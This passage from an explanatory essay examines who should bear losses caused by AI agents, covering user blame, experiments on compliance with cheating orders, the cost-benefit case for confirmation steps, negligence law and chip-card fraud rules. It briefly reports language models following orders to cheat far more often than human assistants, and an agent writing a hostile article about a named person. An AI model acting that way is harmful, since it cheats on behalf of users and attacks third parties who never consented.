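Amazon later gave a more balanced explanation of a different incident, which affected its shopping site. It said its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". But according to Fortune (2026), an internal document had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

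### When the user deserves the blame

Elish's idea does not cover a user who knowingly chooses to cause harm, such as someone who orders an agent to break into a bank. An intent record is excellent evidence against that person, and excusing them because software carried out the order would let people escape responsibility by delegating.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of orders to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by obeying. Language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the task. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But if an agent is less likely than a person to refuse an order, its user has more reason to think before giving it.

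A user can also deserve blame without wanting harm, for instance by letting an agent continue after seeing it send the wrong file twice. The operator of the agent that wrote a hostile article about Shambaugh is harder to judge, because the agent's personality file made such an article more likely but did not include an instruction to write one.

People can blame such users without excusing the developer. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study gave 88 points of blame to the user who ordered the hack and 78 to the developer who had ignored the danger. Moral blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, whereas courts that divide a loss by percentage must reduce one party's share when they increase another's.

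### A confirmation step that costs 2 cents

Deciding who deserves blame is separate from deciding which rule would prevent the most harm. Suppose a confirmation step costs a developer 2 cents per task and prevents a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1,000 loss. Over a million tasks, the step would cost $20,000 and prevent about 100 losses totaling $100,000, five times what it cost.

The step saves 10 cents of loss for every 2 cents spent on it, so it is worthwhile only for a developer that bears more than 20% of the loss. A developer that bears the whole loss will add the step, but one that bears only a tenth will leave it out, because it would save 1 cent for every 2 it spends.

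| Cents per task | Developer pays | Everyone together pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears the whole loss, no step | 10 | 10 |
| Developer bears the whole loss and adds the step | 2 | 2 |
| Developer bears a tenth of the loss, no step | 1 | 10 |
| Developer bears a tenth of the loss and adds the step | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt prevents nothing, but the click moves nine tenths of the loss to the user | 3 | 12 |

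The last row shows the main danger of letting approvals decide who pays. A developer that would otherwise bear the whole loss saves 7 cents per task by adding a useless prompt, while the total cost rises from 10 cents to 12. Such prompts would be easy to design because people approve most of what agents ask. A developer that stayed liable after the user approved would have no reason to spend 2 cents on a prompt that didn't work, and would look for a safeguard that did.

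American negligence law includes a similar comparison. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the expected harm. A court could therefore find the developer careless for leaving out a 2-cent precaution when the expected harm was 10 cents. But if the jury then assigned 90% of the fault to the user for clicking "Allow", the developer's expected cost would fall back to 1 cent.

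Market pressure may lead the developer to add the step anyway when the person who loses money is a customer who notices and blames the agent. The pressure doesn't have to be strong. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss pays $100 per incident, so it would break even on the step if each incident also cost it $100 in lost business, which is five months of revenue from one canceled $20 monthly subscription. But market pressure won't protect the colleague in the Lisbon example, who never bought anything from the developer. It also does little to help people choose a safe agent, because someone who delegates 500 such tasks a year would suffer this loss about once in 20 years.

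Another reply is that users will become careless if someone else always pays. Users know things the developer cannot, such as which weekend they want to travel, and a glance from them may be the easiest precaution. This is a good reason to leave users with part of the loss, though it can be a small part. If the user paid the first $50, as with some unauthorized bank transfers, the developer would still face 9.5 cents of expected loss per task and would add the step. The user would also have some reason to read the prompt.

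### What happened when chip cards arrived

American card networks tried a rule of this kind in October 2015. Before then, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Under the new rule, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted chip technology. A shop that still swiped the magnetic stripe of a chip card had to pay for fraud that a chip reader could have stopped.

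Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at American merchants with chip readers had fallen by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. The chips stopped the fraud, but the rule gave merchants a reason to buy the readers, and it did not make cardholders pay more.

Fraud also moved to transactions where chips don't help. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, such as online purchases with stolen card numbers, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Similarly, if developers were liable for agents' payments but not their emails, they could guard the payments and neglect promises like the one in Davos.

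Britain's chip cards replaced the signature with a PIN. When customers disputed a payment, banks often treated a record of the correct PIN as proof that the customer had made the payment or been careless with the PIN. In 2010 Steven Murdoch and colleagues at Cambridge showed that a criminal could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN, and the shop's terminal would still record the PIN as verified. A victim of this fraud had to persuade the bank that its record was wrong.
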